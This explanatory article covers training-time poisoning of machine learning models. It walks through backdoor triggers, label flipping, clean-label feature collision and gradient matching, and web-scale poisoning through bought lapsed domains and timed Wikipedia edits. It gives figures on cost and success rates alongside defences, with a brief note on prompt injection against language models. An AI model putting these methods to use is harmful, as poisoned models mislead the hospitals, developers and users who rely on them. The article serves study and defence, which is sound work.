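# Dataset, model and algorithm poisoning: how machine learning systems are attacked during training

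## Training-time attacks and the three things they corrupt

In machine learning, a computer program derives its own rules from examples. To build a spam filter, for example, a developer gives a training program many emails that people have already sorted, and the program adjusts the filter until it sorts them the same way. Anyone who can tamper with the examples, the adjustment process or the finished filter can influence which emails it later lets through. Researchers call this poisoning. The first known case dates from 2006 and targeted a system that wrote signatures for recognising computer worms, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

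Exposure to these attacks has grown since then because many organisations no longer build their models from scratch. They download a model that someone else trained, or pay a company to train one, so they depend on training they did not observe.

### From data to a working model

For example, a hospital may want software to flag pneumonia on chest X-rays but have only a few thousand X-rays of its own. These are too few to train a model from scratch, so the hospital relies on an outside developer for most of the work.

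The developer first collects a dataset of many X-rays, each with a label that records the correct answer. An image and its label together form a training example. The developer also chooses a model, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine what it does. The model, written $f_\theta$ where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, takes an image $x$ and returns a probability for each possible label. The weights start out random, so the probabilities are useless at first.

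To improve them the developer needs a loss, a formula that scores how wrong the model is on an example. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A model that gave the right answer a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11 on that example; at a probability of 0.1 the loss is about 2.3. Training is a search for weights that make the total loss over all $N$ examples small:

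$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so the training program works by gradient steps. It takes a small batch of examples and computes the gradient, meaning how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. Then it moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

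The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The program repeats this update many thousands of times. Neither formula has a term for where an example came from or whether its label is correct, so a false label changes the weights by the same rule as a true one.

Once the loss stops falling, the developer measures the model's accuracy on a validation set, which is a set of labelled examples held out from training, and saves the weights to a file. Many developers upload this file to a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face from which others can download it. A model that has been broadly trained and is ready for others to adapt is called a pretrained model.

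The hospital downloads a pretrained model and fine-tunes it, continuing the gradient steps on its own smaller set of records and sometimes adjusting only the last few layers. According to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), fine-tuning an image model of the time took a few hours on a single graphics processor, while training one from scratch took weeks on many processors. In the last stage, deployment, the hospital connects the model to its imaging system and uses its predictions on new patients, leaving the weights fixed. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, go through much the same stages, but they learn from web text instead of X-rays and usually undergo several rounds of further training before release.

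### Attacks on training and attacks on inputs

A training-time attack corrupts a model's training data, training procedure or stored weights. Much of the research on machine learning security instead studies inputs crafted to fool a finished model, which leave its weights unchanged. For example, a few pieces of tape on a stop sign can make a vision system report a different sign. In prompt injection, the equivalent for language models, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or document. A model that reads the page may follow the instruction, because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel.

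A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a condition chosen by the attacker holds, and the pattern or condition that activates it is the trigger. The attacker needs both kinds of access, first to put the backdoor into the model's weights and later to present an input that carries the trigger. This counts as a training-time attack because the first step changes the model. Gu and colleagues point out that planting a backdoor also lets the attacker use any sticker as the trigger, including one that nobody would notice, instead of having to search for stickers that happen to cause errors in an unmodified model.

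When a system keeps learning from what users send it, an input can later become a training example. Most of the real incidents that Vassilev and colleagues list involve such systems. Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay in 2016 after users corrupted it in less than a day, and at about the same time attackers sent millions of emails to try to shift Gmail's spam filter.

### Comiter's three classes

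*Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019), a report for policymakers, separates input attacks from poisoning attacks, then divides poisoning attacks by whether the attacker targets the dataset, the algorithm or the model itself.

Comiter's Belfer Center report describes dataset poisoning as an attacker adding wrong or mislabelled examples to the training data. In his example, a face recognition lock should admit Alice and reject Bob. An attacker swaps some of the pictures labelled "Alice" for pictures of Bob, and the lock learns to open for him. Comiter also includes attacks that never touch the stored data. An attacker who knows how someone gathers data can manipulate what the sensors or web crawlers will find, so the collector accurately records what the attacker has staged.

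Comiter bases his category of algorithm poisoning almost entirely on federated learning, in which many participants train a model on their own devices and send model updates, not data, to a server that combines them. Each participant controls both the data and the software on their device, so a malicious participant can send whatever update serves the attack. Comiter says little about other ways to corrupt a training procedure, such as tampering with the code that a single developer runs.

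Model poisoning, in his scheme, is closer to ordinary hacking. A trained model is a file, so an intruder can alter or replace it. This can happen at several points between the developer and the user, so users may run compromised weights even if the developer verified every training example.

Other authors use these names differently, especially "model poisoning". Vassilev and colleagues apply it to both malicious federated updates and tampered models from suppliers, and Comiter himself uses it for federated attacks when discussing algorithm poisoning. Here, dataset poisoning means adding, changing or removing training examples so that the resulting model serves the attacker. Algorithm poisoning means corrupting the procedure that turns data into a model, including the updates that participants send in federated learning. Model poisoning means altering or replacing a trained model before someone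 else uses it.

### Where the hospital is exposed

Set against the hospital's X-ray project, each class turns out to have two ways in, one before the download and one after it.

| Step | Who carries it out | What an attacker could corrupt | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting images for pretraining | Developer | Public images and their labels | Dataset poisoning |
| Pretraining | Developer, perhaps with partner hospitals | Training code, or the updates that partners send | Algorithm poisoning |
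| Publishing and downloading | Developer, model hub, hospital | The weights file | Model poisoning |
| Assembling records for fine-tuning | Hospital staff | Scans, labels, clinical notes | Dataset poisoning |
| Fine-tuning | Hospital or an outside service | Training code and settings | Algorithm poisoning |
| Storing the adapted model | Hospital | The weights file on its own server | Model poisoning |

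The hospital can inspect what is in the lower half of the table, but being in-house does not make it safe. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) builds its threat model around insiders such as radiology technicians, documentation staff and research coordinators. They have no access to the training code, but they don't need it because their job involves adding data to the hospital's systems. The paper also covers a compromised institution in a federated project, and a vendor whose poisoned pretrained model reaches between 50 and 200 institutions at once. That figure comes from one of the paper's eight scenarios, which it labels as projections rather than documented incidents.

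An attack can also come from an outside service. Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *BAPLe++*, consider a provider that receives clean, correctly labelled data from a medical customer and returns a backdoored adaptation of the customer's model. The adaptation is a learned prompt, a small set of numbers that changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights. The customer would find nothing wrong if it audited the records it had sent.

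### What attackers want

The crudest aim is general degradation, which means making the model bad at its whole task. In 2008, researchers did this to a spam filter by training it on emails labeled "spam" that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, so the filter began to block legitimate mail too. Comiter adds that an attacker may want the operators to stop using the system. If a security alarm goes off for every stray cat, its operators may switch it off, and a real intruder can then enter undetected.

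More selective attackers want chosen errors, meaning wrong answers on particular inputs and normal behaviour elsewhere. An enemy might want an aircraft detector to miss certain aircraft. Abtahi and colleagues imagine a radiology model that overlooks early lung cancers in some demographic groups, and suggest that staff could mistake the pattern for a familiar health care disparity. A chosen error needs no trigger because the affected inputs occur anyway. A backdoor gives finer control because the error appears only when the attacker's signal is present.

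An attacker may also aim to steal data, in which case the victim's predictions may never go wrong. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) shows that an attacker can tamper with a pretrained model's weights and later reconstruct individual records from the victim's fine-tuning data, such as the hospital's patient records. The paper also tests models fine-tuned with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a model can reveal about any one record, and concludes that the loose limits common in practice are not secure when the starting model is untrustworthy. Another paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024), studies membership inference, a weaker form of theft in which the attacker learns only whether a given record was in the training data. Even that can reveal a patient's diagnosis if the dataset covers a rare disease. The poisoned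 models in this study leaked membership at a significantly higher rate than ordinary ones.

### Why a backdoored model passes an accuracy test

Researchers judge a backdoor by two measures, and a successful backdoor scores high on both. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model gets right. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker intended. This rate should exclude inputs for which the attacker's intended answer is also the correct one.

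A user's acceptance test measures only the first. In the set-up of Gu and colleagues, the user demands some minimum accuracy $a^*$ on a private validation set and rejects any model that falls short. The attacker therefore needs weights that reach $a^*$ on clean inputs and give the wrong output on triggered ones. These demands concern different inputs, so one set of weights can meet both, and the attacker can train for both at once. With $\mathcal{D}_c$ for the clean examples, $\mathcal{D}_p$ for the poisoned ones, $\mathcal{B}(x)$ for an image with the trigger added and $t$ for the label that the attacker wants, the training objective becomes

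$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in \mathcal{D}_c} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y) + \sum_{(x,y)\in \mathcal{D}_p} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(\mathcal{B}(x)), t)$$

The left-hand sum is the honest developer's loss from earlier. The attacker trains the model on the same task as the honest developer and adds a second task, so clean accuracy stays high.

The attacker picks a trigger that seldom or never occurs in normal use, which helps the attack go unnoticed in testing. Suppose the hospital tests its model on 10,000 X-rays and one of them contains the trigger by accident. Even if the model fails on that image, its accuracy drops by only 0.01 percentage points.

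Experiments in quite different fields show that a backdoor can leave a model's accuracy almost unchanged. The road-sign classifier that Gu and colleagues backdoored, with a yellow sticky note on a stop sign as one of the triggers, lost less than 1% of its accuracy on clean images. *Unveiling potential threats* (2024) reports similar tests on models that biologists use to analyse single cells. A normally fine-tuned version of one such model, GeneFormer, had an accuracy of 0.862, while the backdoored version had an accuracy of 0.857 and an average attack success rate of 100%. For another, scBERT, the backdoored version was slightly more accurate, at 0.968 against 0.966, so a buyer choosing between the two on accuracy would have picked it.

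Standard tests can also miss poisoning that involves no trigger, although the evidence for this is less clear. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, was fine-tuned on clean and on poisoned data for tasks about vaccines, drugs and recommended tests. Every version then took the same general medical exams. The paper reports similar scores, and many were close. On the MedQA exam, the drug model scored 80.8% after clean training and 80.2% after poisoned training. On PubMedQA, the gap was larger, with scores of 67.7% and 61.2%. But someone who had only the poisoned model would have had little reason to find 61.2% odd, because the three clean models ranged from 61.6% to 67.7% on that exam.

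The hospital has no clean copy of the model it downloaded to compare it with, and it cannot measure an attack success rate without knowing the trigger. The trigger need not be something a person would see in an image. *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* (Joe, Park and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoor in a model that uses electronic health records to predict deaths. The trigger was the pattern of which values were missing from a patient's record.

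## How poisoned examples change what a model learns

An attacker who runs the training, as in *BadNets*, can write a backdoor directly into the training objective. If the attacker can only add or change examples, they cannot edit the weights directly, so they have to predict what an honest training program will do with the data.

### Choosing poison as a two-level problem

Researchers describe this task as one optimisation problem nested inside another. Let $D$ be the clean data, $P$ the poison, and $\mathcal{C}$ the set of all poisons within the attacker's means, such as "at most 50 extra images". A function $A$ scores how well a trained model serves the attacker:

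$$\max_{P\in\mathcal{C}} A(\theta^*(P)) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(P) \in \arg\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D\cup P}\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),y)$$

The right-hand part is ordinary training on the poisoned data. On the left, the attacker searches for the poison that produces the model with the highest score, $A$. What $A$ measures depends on the attacker's aim. For general degradation, which *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) calls indiscriminate poisoning, $A$ would be the error rate on clean inputs. For targeted poisoning, which aims to cause chosen errors, it would be the error rate on the chosen inputs. For a backdoor, it would be the attack success rate.

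Suppose a simple classifier sorts numbers into two classes. Its training data contain 100 values per class, spread evenly within 2 of the class mean, which is 0 for the first class and 10 for the second. Training computes the two means and places a threshold at their midpoint, 5. An attacker then adds ten points with the value 30 and labels them as the first class. The mean of that class becomes 300/110, or 2.73, and the threshold moves to (2.73 + 10)/2, or 6.36.

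All 200 clean values still fall on the correct side of the threshold, so an accuracy test on similar data would not reveal the poisoning. But the classifier now misclassifies an unusual member of the second class with a value of 6, which the clean classifier would have got right. With fifty poisoned points instead of ten, the threshold reaches 10 and the classifier gets half of the second class wrong.

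The defender could clip the data, replacing every value above 12 with 12, or use medians instead of means. The table gives the resulting thresholds.

| Training rule | No poison | 10 points at 30 | 50 points at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | 5 | 6.36 | 10 |
| Means after clipping at 12 | 5 | 5.55 | 7 |
| Medians | 5 | 5.10 | 5.51 |

The median holds up best because adding ten points to a sorted list moves its middle by only five places, however extreme those points are. It fails once a class has as many poisoned points as clean ones. Clipping needs a limit chosen in advance, and an attacker who knows the limit can place the poisoned points at 12 from the start without weakening the attack. Clean points in the second class also have values near 12, so the poisoned points stand out only if someone compares each value with its label.

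### Searching for the worst example to add

In the toy example, a short formula gives the trained model, so the attacker can work out where to put the poison. Most models have no such formula, so the attacker would have to train a model on each candidate poison to score how well it works. Even a small image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values to vary. The score can also have many separate peaks, so a search may stop at one well below the highest.

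Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, found a workable approximation for one family of models. A support vector machine places a boundary between two classes with as wide a gap as possible. Only examples at the edges of the gap, or on the wrong side of those edges, affect where the boundary goes. An attacker can use the known mathematical conditions for the best boundary to calculate how it would shift if one training example moved slightly.

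The method starts with an example from the class under attack and flips its label. It then computes which small change to the example would raise the loss on a validation set fastest, makes that change and updates the classifier. It repeats these steps until the loss stops rising. The calculation is valid only for small steps, and the search finds a local peak in the loss, which may not be the highest.

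Biggio and colleagues tested this on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In the runs they show, adding a single image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each run began by flipping the image's label, and the error was significantly lower at that point than at the end, so much of the increase came from the search that then altered the image. In one run, the lower part of a 7 labelled "1" straightened until the image resembled a 1. The attacker in these tests knew the whole training set, an assumption they call generally unrealistic. One image in about 100 is also a larger share than most later attacks use.

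Neural networks are harder to attack in this way. Their final weights result from thousands of gradient steps, each dependent on the last, and the attacker would have to trace the effect of one pixel through all of them. Muñoz-González and colleagues traced it through a few steps in 2017. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues report in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) that the 2017 team had to craft poisons one at a time and applied the method only to a single-layer network. Goldblum and colleagues treat most other attacks as shortcuts to the same two-level problem. The shortcuts depend on whether the attacker can change the labels, the inputs or both.

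### Label flipping

In label flipping, the attacker changes the labels of some examples but not the inputs. This suits an insider who can edit diagnoses but cannot alter scans.

Random label errors do surprisingly little harm when there is enough data. Suppose that each of two possible labels flips with probability $\eta$, and that a rule has a true error rate $R$. The rule then disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of

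$$\eta + (1-2\eta)R$$

With 20% of labels flipped, a rule that is wrong 2% of the time appears wrong 21.2% of the time, and a rule that is wrong 10% of the time appears wrong 26% of the time, so the better rule still looks better. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains that ordinary training can still succeed on such data because the rules keep their order. This ordering holds at any flip rate below one half, although the learner needs more examples as the rate rises.

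An attacker avoids this averaging by choosing which labels to flip. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes an attack by Xiao and Eckert that searches for the flips that most increase a support vector machine's error. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) includes FLIP, a more recent method that plants a backdoor using labels alone.

Label flipping has the weakness of leaving evidence in the dataset, where a reviewer can find a picture of a dog labelled "fish". The attacker also needs some control over labelling, which an outsider often lacks because the victim's own staff or an external tool assigns the labels.

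### Clean-label poisoning

Clean-label attacks remove both obstacles. The attacker supplies an image that a human would label correctly and lets the victim label it. The attacker has made small changes to the image's pixels that affect training in a way the labeller cannot see.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, did this by feature collision. The early layers of an image network turn a picture into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer draws a boundary between classes in the space of those features. Two pictures that look different to a person can have nearly the same features. Let $f(x)$ be the features of $x$. The attacker picks a target $t$, the image that the model should later get wrong, and a base image $b$ from the class in which the target should land. The poison $p$ solves

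$$p = \arg\min_x \|f(x)-f(t)\|^2 + \beta\|x-b\|^2$$

The first term moves the poison towards the target in feature space, the second keeps it looking like the base image, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. If the base is a dog and the target is a particular fish, a person labels the poison "dog" even though its features match those of the fish. When the victim trains the last layer, the decision boundary rotates to put the poison on the dog side, and the target fish usually ends up on that side too.

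Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on a network pretrained by other researchers. The victim retrained only the last layer, using 900 pictures of dogs and 900 of fish. They ran the attack 1,099 times with a different target each time. A single poisoned image was enough each time, and overall accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of only 0.2 percentage points. They warn that a perfect score is not typical. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights for 1,801 examples, so training could always find a way to fit the poison. The attacker also knew the pretrained network and its weights, which is plausible when the victim starts from a public model, as the hospital does.

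The attack became much weaker when the victim retrained every layer. A single poison then failed because the early layers adjusted to give the poisoned dog image the features of an ordinary dog again, without changing how the model classified the target. Shafahi and colleagues overcame this by overlaying a faint copy of the target, at up to 30% opacity, on 50 different base images. This succeeded about 60% of the time for one pair of classes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The attack worked more often on targets that were already hard to classify, at 70% against 53% for random ones.

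*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu et al., 2019) presents an attack that does not assume the attacker knows the victim's model. It surrounds the target with several poisons in feature space, so that the region between them would fall into the wrong class. A benchmark that Goldblum and colleagues discuss still found feature collision unreliable against models whose design the attacker does not know.

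These attacks suited pretrained models. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) was the first to make clean-label poisoning work on deep networks trained from random weights. It returned to the two-level problem, following the poison's effect through two training steps at a time and averaging over 24 models at different stages of training. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) put the computation this required at the equivalent of 8,893 full passes over the training data, and proposed gradient matching, which requires less.

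Gradient matching uses the fact that a network changes only by gradient steps. If an attacker could insert the target $x_t$ with the wrong label $y_a$, its gradient would push the weights towards the wrong answer. The attacker cannot do that, but can alter correctly labelled images so that their combined gradient points in almost the same direction. The attack takes a normally trained model with weights $\theta$ and minimises

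$$1 - \cos\left(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_t),y_a),\ \sum_{(x,y)\in P}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),y)\right)$$

This quantity is 0 when the two directions coincide. As long as they stay close and the steps are small, each step that lowers the victim's training loss also lowers the loss on the attacker's wrong answer. The attacker matches the directions at only one set of weights, and the match may not hold at the many others that the victim's training passes through. Geiping and colleagues measured the alignment between the two directions during training and found that it stayed positive throughout in the poisoned model.

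On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images altered, the attack succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison and about 1% for feature collision. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images, altering one image in 2,000 by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255 succeeded 80% of the time. Making the poison took under four hours on one graphics processor. These rates come from tests on ten target images, with eight newly trained victim models for each.

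The attack succeeded less often under less favourable conditions. Many developers randomly crop and flip their images during training, which cut the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 32.5%. The rate rose to about 91% when Geiping and colleagues simulated the same cropping and flipping while making the poison. On a separate benchmark with 100 fixed scenarios and fainter changes to the poisoned images, poisons made with one network design succeeded 45% of the time on that design and 8% on a quite different one. Making the poison with several designs raised the success rate on the different design to 35%. Against Google's commercial training service, the attacker's label became the top prediction in one run out of five.

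### Planting a backdoor through data alone

A clean-label attack of this kind affects only the inputs the attacker chose in advance, while backdoor poisoning affects any input that carries the trigger. The attacker adds examples in which the trigger always appears with the same target label, and the model learns this association along with the other patterns in the data.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor without controlling the training or knowing the model or its data. They tested a face recognition system trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, where the attacker wants to be recognized as one of those people. In one version, the trigger is a pair of purple sunglasses. The attacker adds the sunglasses to pictures of other people and labels every picture with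 the target person's name. With 57 such pictures in the training set, the model classified over 90% of test images with the sunglasses as the target person, each with a probability above 0.85.

The attack also works when the sunglasses are hard to see in the training data. Chen and colleagues blended them in at 20% opacity, then used them at full opacity in the test. Again, 57 pictures were enough for a success rate above 90%. A narrower attack, in which the trigger is one particular photograph with slight variations, needed only five.

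These 57 pictures are less than 0.01% of the dataset, but they would make up roughly a tenth of all pictures under a typical target's name, since the average person in the dataset has about 470 images. Because their labels are false, a reviewer could find them by comparing the faces under each name, but probably not by inspecting a random sample of the whole dataset.

Later researchers reduced the amount of poisoned data further by choosing which examples should carry the trigger. Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, poisoned 0.1% of the training data of a model that judges whether a piece of code is vulnerable. They preferred examples on which the trigger itself, rather than some other feature of the code, moved a scoring model towards the target answer. When the trigger was an inserted statement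 that has no effect on the program, the attack success rate was 70.7% for one type of statement and 73.9% for another. These rates overstate the effect of the poisoning, because an unpoisoned model already gave the target answer on more than half of these inputs. The poisoning added 14.0 and 18.1 percentage points, compared with 3.9 and 2.4 when the examples were chosen at random.

### How much malicious data any learner can tolerate

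A better learning algorithm might resist some of these attacks, but no algorithm can tolerate an unlimited share of malicious data. *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Kearns and Li, 1993) studies a learner who receives examples one by one. Each example is honest with probability $1-\eta$. Otherwise it can be anything, chosen by an adversary who has unlimited computing power and knows both the correct rule and the state of the learning algorithm. If the malicious share $\eta$ reaches $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, no algorithm can in general guarantee an error rate below $\varepsilon$.

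The argument needs only two candidate rules that agree on everything except one kind of input, which makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of honest data. The adversary spends every malicious example on that kind of input and gives it the label that the false rule would give. The learner then sees the input with its true label at a rate of $(1-\eta)\varepsilon$, and with the false label at a rate of $\eta$. These rates are equal when

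$$\eta = (1-\eta)\varepsilon, \quad \text{so} \quad \eta = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

At that point the data look the same whichever rule is correct. The learner must choose one label for the disputed input, and under one of the two rules that choice gives an error rate of $\varepsilon$. More data cannot help, because the extra examples arrive in the same proportions. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* also states that the limit holds for any sample size. A hospital that wants an error rate below 5% needs the malicious share of its training examples to stay below 4.8%.

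*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives a higher value for Kearns and Li's limit, $2\varepsilon/(1+2\varepsilon)$, which is about twice as large when $\varepsilon$ is small. The same argument leads to this figure if the learner may guess at random on disputed inputs, since a guess is wrong only half the time. With either limit, the tolerable share of poisoned data is about as small as the target error. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) similarly describes the share of corrupted data as essentially a floor on the achievable error.

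Kearns and Li found efficient algorithms that reach the limit for some simple classes of rules, so keeping the share of poisoned data below it can be enough. But the limit concerns the error rate over all inputs. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) notes that this early theory leaves out attacks on chosen test inputs. Misclassifying one fish hardly changes the overall error rate, so the gradient-matching attack could succeed by poisoning 0.05% of the data even when that rate is very low.

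### Filtering out the poison

The most direct defence is to remove suspicious examples before training. An outlier filter measures how far each example lies from the rest of its class and discards the most distant. In the toy dataset, it would remove the points at 30. But an attacker can choose poisoned examples that pass the filter. Shafahi and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Steinhardt and colleagues in which changing 3% of the training set reduced test accuracy by 11%, even under strong defences.

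Filters for neural networks usually compare features instead of raw pixels. This helps against feature collision, whose poisons have features close to the target's class and far from their own. But Geiping and colleagues found that filters did little better than removing images at random against gradient matching, because its poisoned images were distributed in feature space much like clean ones.

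Another filter, called spectral signatures, looks for a group of examples that are unusual in the same way. The defender trains a model, then collects the features it computes for the examples with each label and subtracts that label's average. For each label, the defender finds the direction in which the features vary most and removes the examples that lie furthest along it, then retrains the model on the remaining data. The method targets backdoors, because a model that has learned a trigger tends to give every triggered example the same strong feature.

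How much that direction stands out depends on the share of poisoned examples. If they make up a share $p$ of a class and lie at a distance $\Delta$ from the clean ones, they add $p(1-p)\Delta^2$ to the variance in their direction. Suppose $\Delta$ is 5, clean examples have a variance of 1 in that direction, and some harmless direction, such as the brightness of the photograph, has a variance of 2. If 10% of the class is poisoned, the variance in the poison's direction rises to 3.25, and the method finds it. At 1% the variance is only 1.25, so the method picks out brightness and the defender removes unusually bright photographs instead. Lee and colleagues give this as one reason for attackers to keep the poisoned share low, since many detection methods rely on statistical traces that grow with that share.

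A defender can also leave the poison in place and limit the influence of every example. Differentially private training does this by adding noise to the gradients. When Geiping and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned, pushing the attack's success rate below 15% lowered validation accuracy by more than 20%.

### Voting with a guarantee

A filter that stops existing attacks may fail against an attack designed to evade it. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a particular prediction. One way to get such a proof is to divide the training data into separate parts, train a model on each part and combine the models' predictions by vote.

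Suppose 100 models are each trained on a separate part of the data, and 60 of them classify an X-ray as showing pneumonia while 40 do not. Each training example belongs to only one part, so an inserted example can affect only one model. In the worst case, nine inserted examples change nine of the 60 votes, which leaves a 51 to 49 majority for pneumonia. A tenth could produce a tie. The proof requires no knowledge of the attack, and it covers flipped labels, clean-label poison and backdoors.

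The proof depends on how the defender divides the data. If the defender sorts examples into parts by their position in a list, one insertion near the top could shift all the others and change every model. Each example must therefore be assigned to a part based only on its own content. Altering an existing example can then affect two models, the one that loses the original and the one that receives the altered version, so the same 60 to 40 vote is certain to survive only four alterations. The guarantee also covers only whether the prediction changes, so if the 60 models were wrong before the attack, they may stay wrong.

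The drawback is that each model learns from only a hundredth of the data. Biggio and colleagues could separate two handwritten digits with 100 examples and an error rate of 2% to 5%, but most medical tasks are harder. If the hospital has 5,000 X-rays, each model gets about 50. Voting cancels some individual errors, but it cannot make up for what most of the models haven't learned. A rare finding that appears in 40 of the X-rays is missing from at least 60 of the 100 parts, so the models trained on it can be outvoted. Using ten models would give each one more data, but a single inserted example might then be enough to change the result of a six-to-four vote.

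Even 100 models in full agreement are guaranteed to withstand only 49 inserted examples, fewer than the 57 pictures with sunglasses in Chen and colleagues' attack. A larger attack might still fail, since one poisoned example will not always change a model's vote, but the proof no longer applies. The proof also assumes that the models share nothing except their training method. If the hospital starts all 100 from the same downloaded model to make up for the lack of data, the guarantee covers only the hospital's own X-rays, and a backdoor in the downloaded weights could affect all 100 models.

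## How poisoned data enters large training sets, and how much is needed

The attacks described so far depend on the attacker's examples reaching the training set. Adding them to a hospital's own records takes an insider. But the model the hospital downloads may have been trained on billions of web pages and images, and outsiders can change some of those without breaking into anything.

### Buying lapsed websites

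Many large image datasets list the web addresses of images instead of storing the images. LAION-5B, for example, contains five billion addresses, each with a caption. Its maintainers don't distribute the images because they would fill several hundred terabytes and raise privacy and copyright problems. Developers download the images from the original sites, sometimes years after the maintainers compiled the list. By then, whoever controls a site may have put a different image at the same address.

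Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainers and the developers see different versions of the data. An attacker can legally take over a site by buying its domain name after the owner's registration lapses. In the datasets the researchers examined, between 0.09% and 6.5% of the images were on lapsed domains, and the oldest datasets had the highest shares. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60.

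New datasets are vulnerable too. Collecting COYO-700M took nearly a year, so some of the domains hosting its images had expired by its release in August 2022. On the day of release, an attacker could have spent $1,000 on expired domains and controlled 0.1% of the images.

The buyer of a site can replace the pictures but not their captions, which are part of the published list. An attacker who wants a model to mistake a certain picture for a violin therefore looks for lapsed sites with pictures whose captions already mention violins. Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The attack succeeded 60% of the time in making the trained model mislabel a chosen picture. A similar attack, meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe, succeeded over 90% of the time.

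Developers still download these images years later. Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains per dataset and logged the requests, without serving any images. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for altered images on sites with new owners, which would suggest that someone had already tried the attack. The only match was a domain reseller whose site answered every image request with an advertisement.

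### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Most large text datasets include Wikipedia, where volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes. Wikipedia forbids developers from crawling the live site and instead publishes a complete copy twice a month. If a malicious edit is live when the copying program reaches the article, it stays in that copy even if a volunteer removes it from the site a minute later. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning.

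The copying takes nearly a day. The program goes through the articles in the same order and at nearly the same pace each time, so an attacker can predict when it will reach most articles to within about 30 minutes. The attacker has to edit an article before the program reaches it, but not so early that volunteers have time to undo the change. In 18 months of edit records, about a third of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. From these records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could get into the copies of 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that bans and limits on the rate of editing would keep a real attacker below these figures.

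### Fixes and their adoption

Maintainers can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file changes. The developer's software recomputes the hash after the download and discards any image whose hash doesn't match the published one.

However, the check also rejects harmless changes, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in the CC3M dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the images still available. Looser hashes ignore small changes, but an attacker can design an image to fool them.

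For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggest copying the articles in random order over 24 hours. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism on the English site, so an attacker who cannot predict the time of copying would fail for about

$$1 - \frac{2.5}{24} \approx 90\%$$

of articles. This assumes the attacker does not keep restoring the edit from new accounts. Wikipedia could also hold each copy back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime.

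These defences have been only partly adopted. Six datasets, including CC3M and LAION-400M, now come with hashes. Carlini and colleagues also gave img2dataset, the tool behind about three quarters of the download requests they logged, an option to check hashes. But three datasets released after their paper first appeared had no hashes. Developers may also not check the hashes that maintainers publish. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness in how it makes copies of the site, but the paper reports no change to the process.

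### Posting comments on other people's pages

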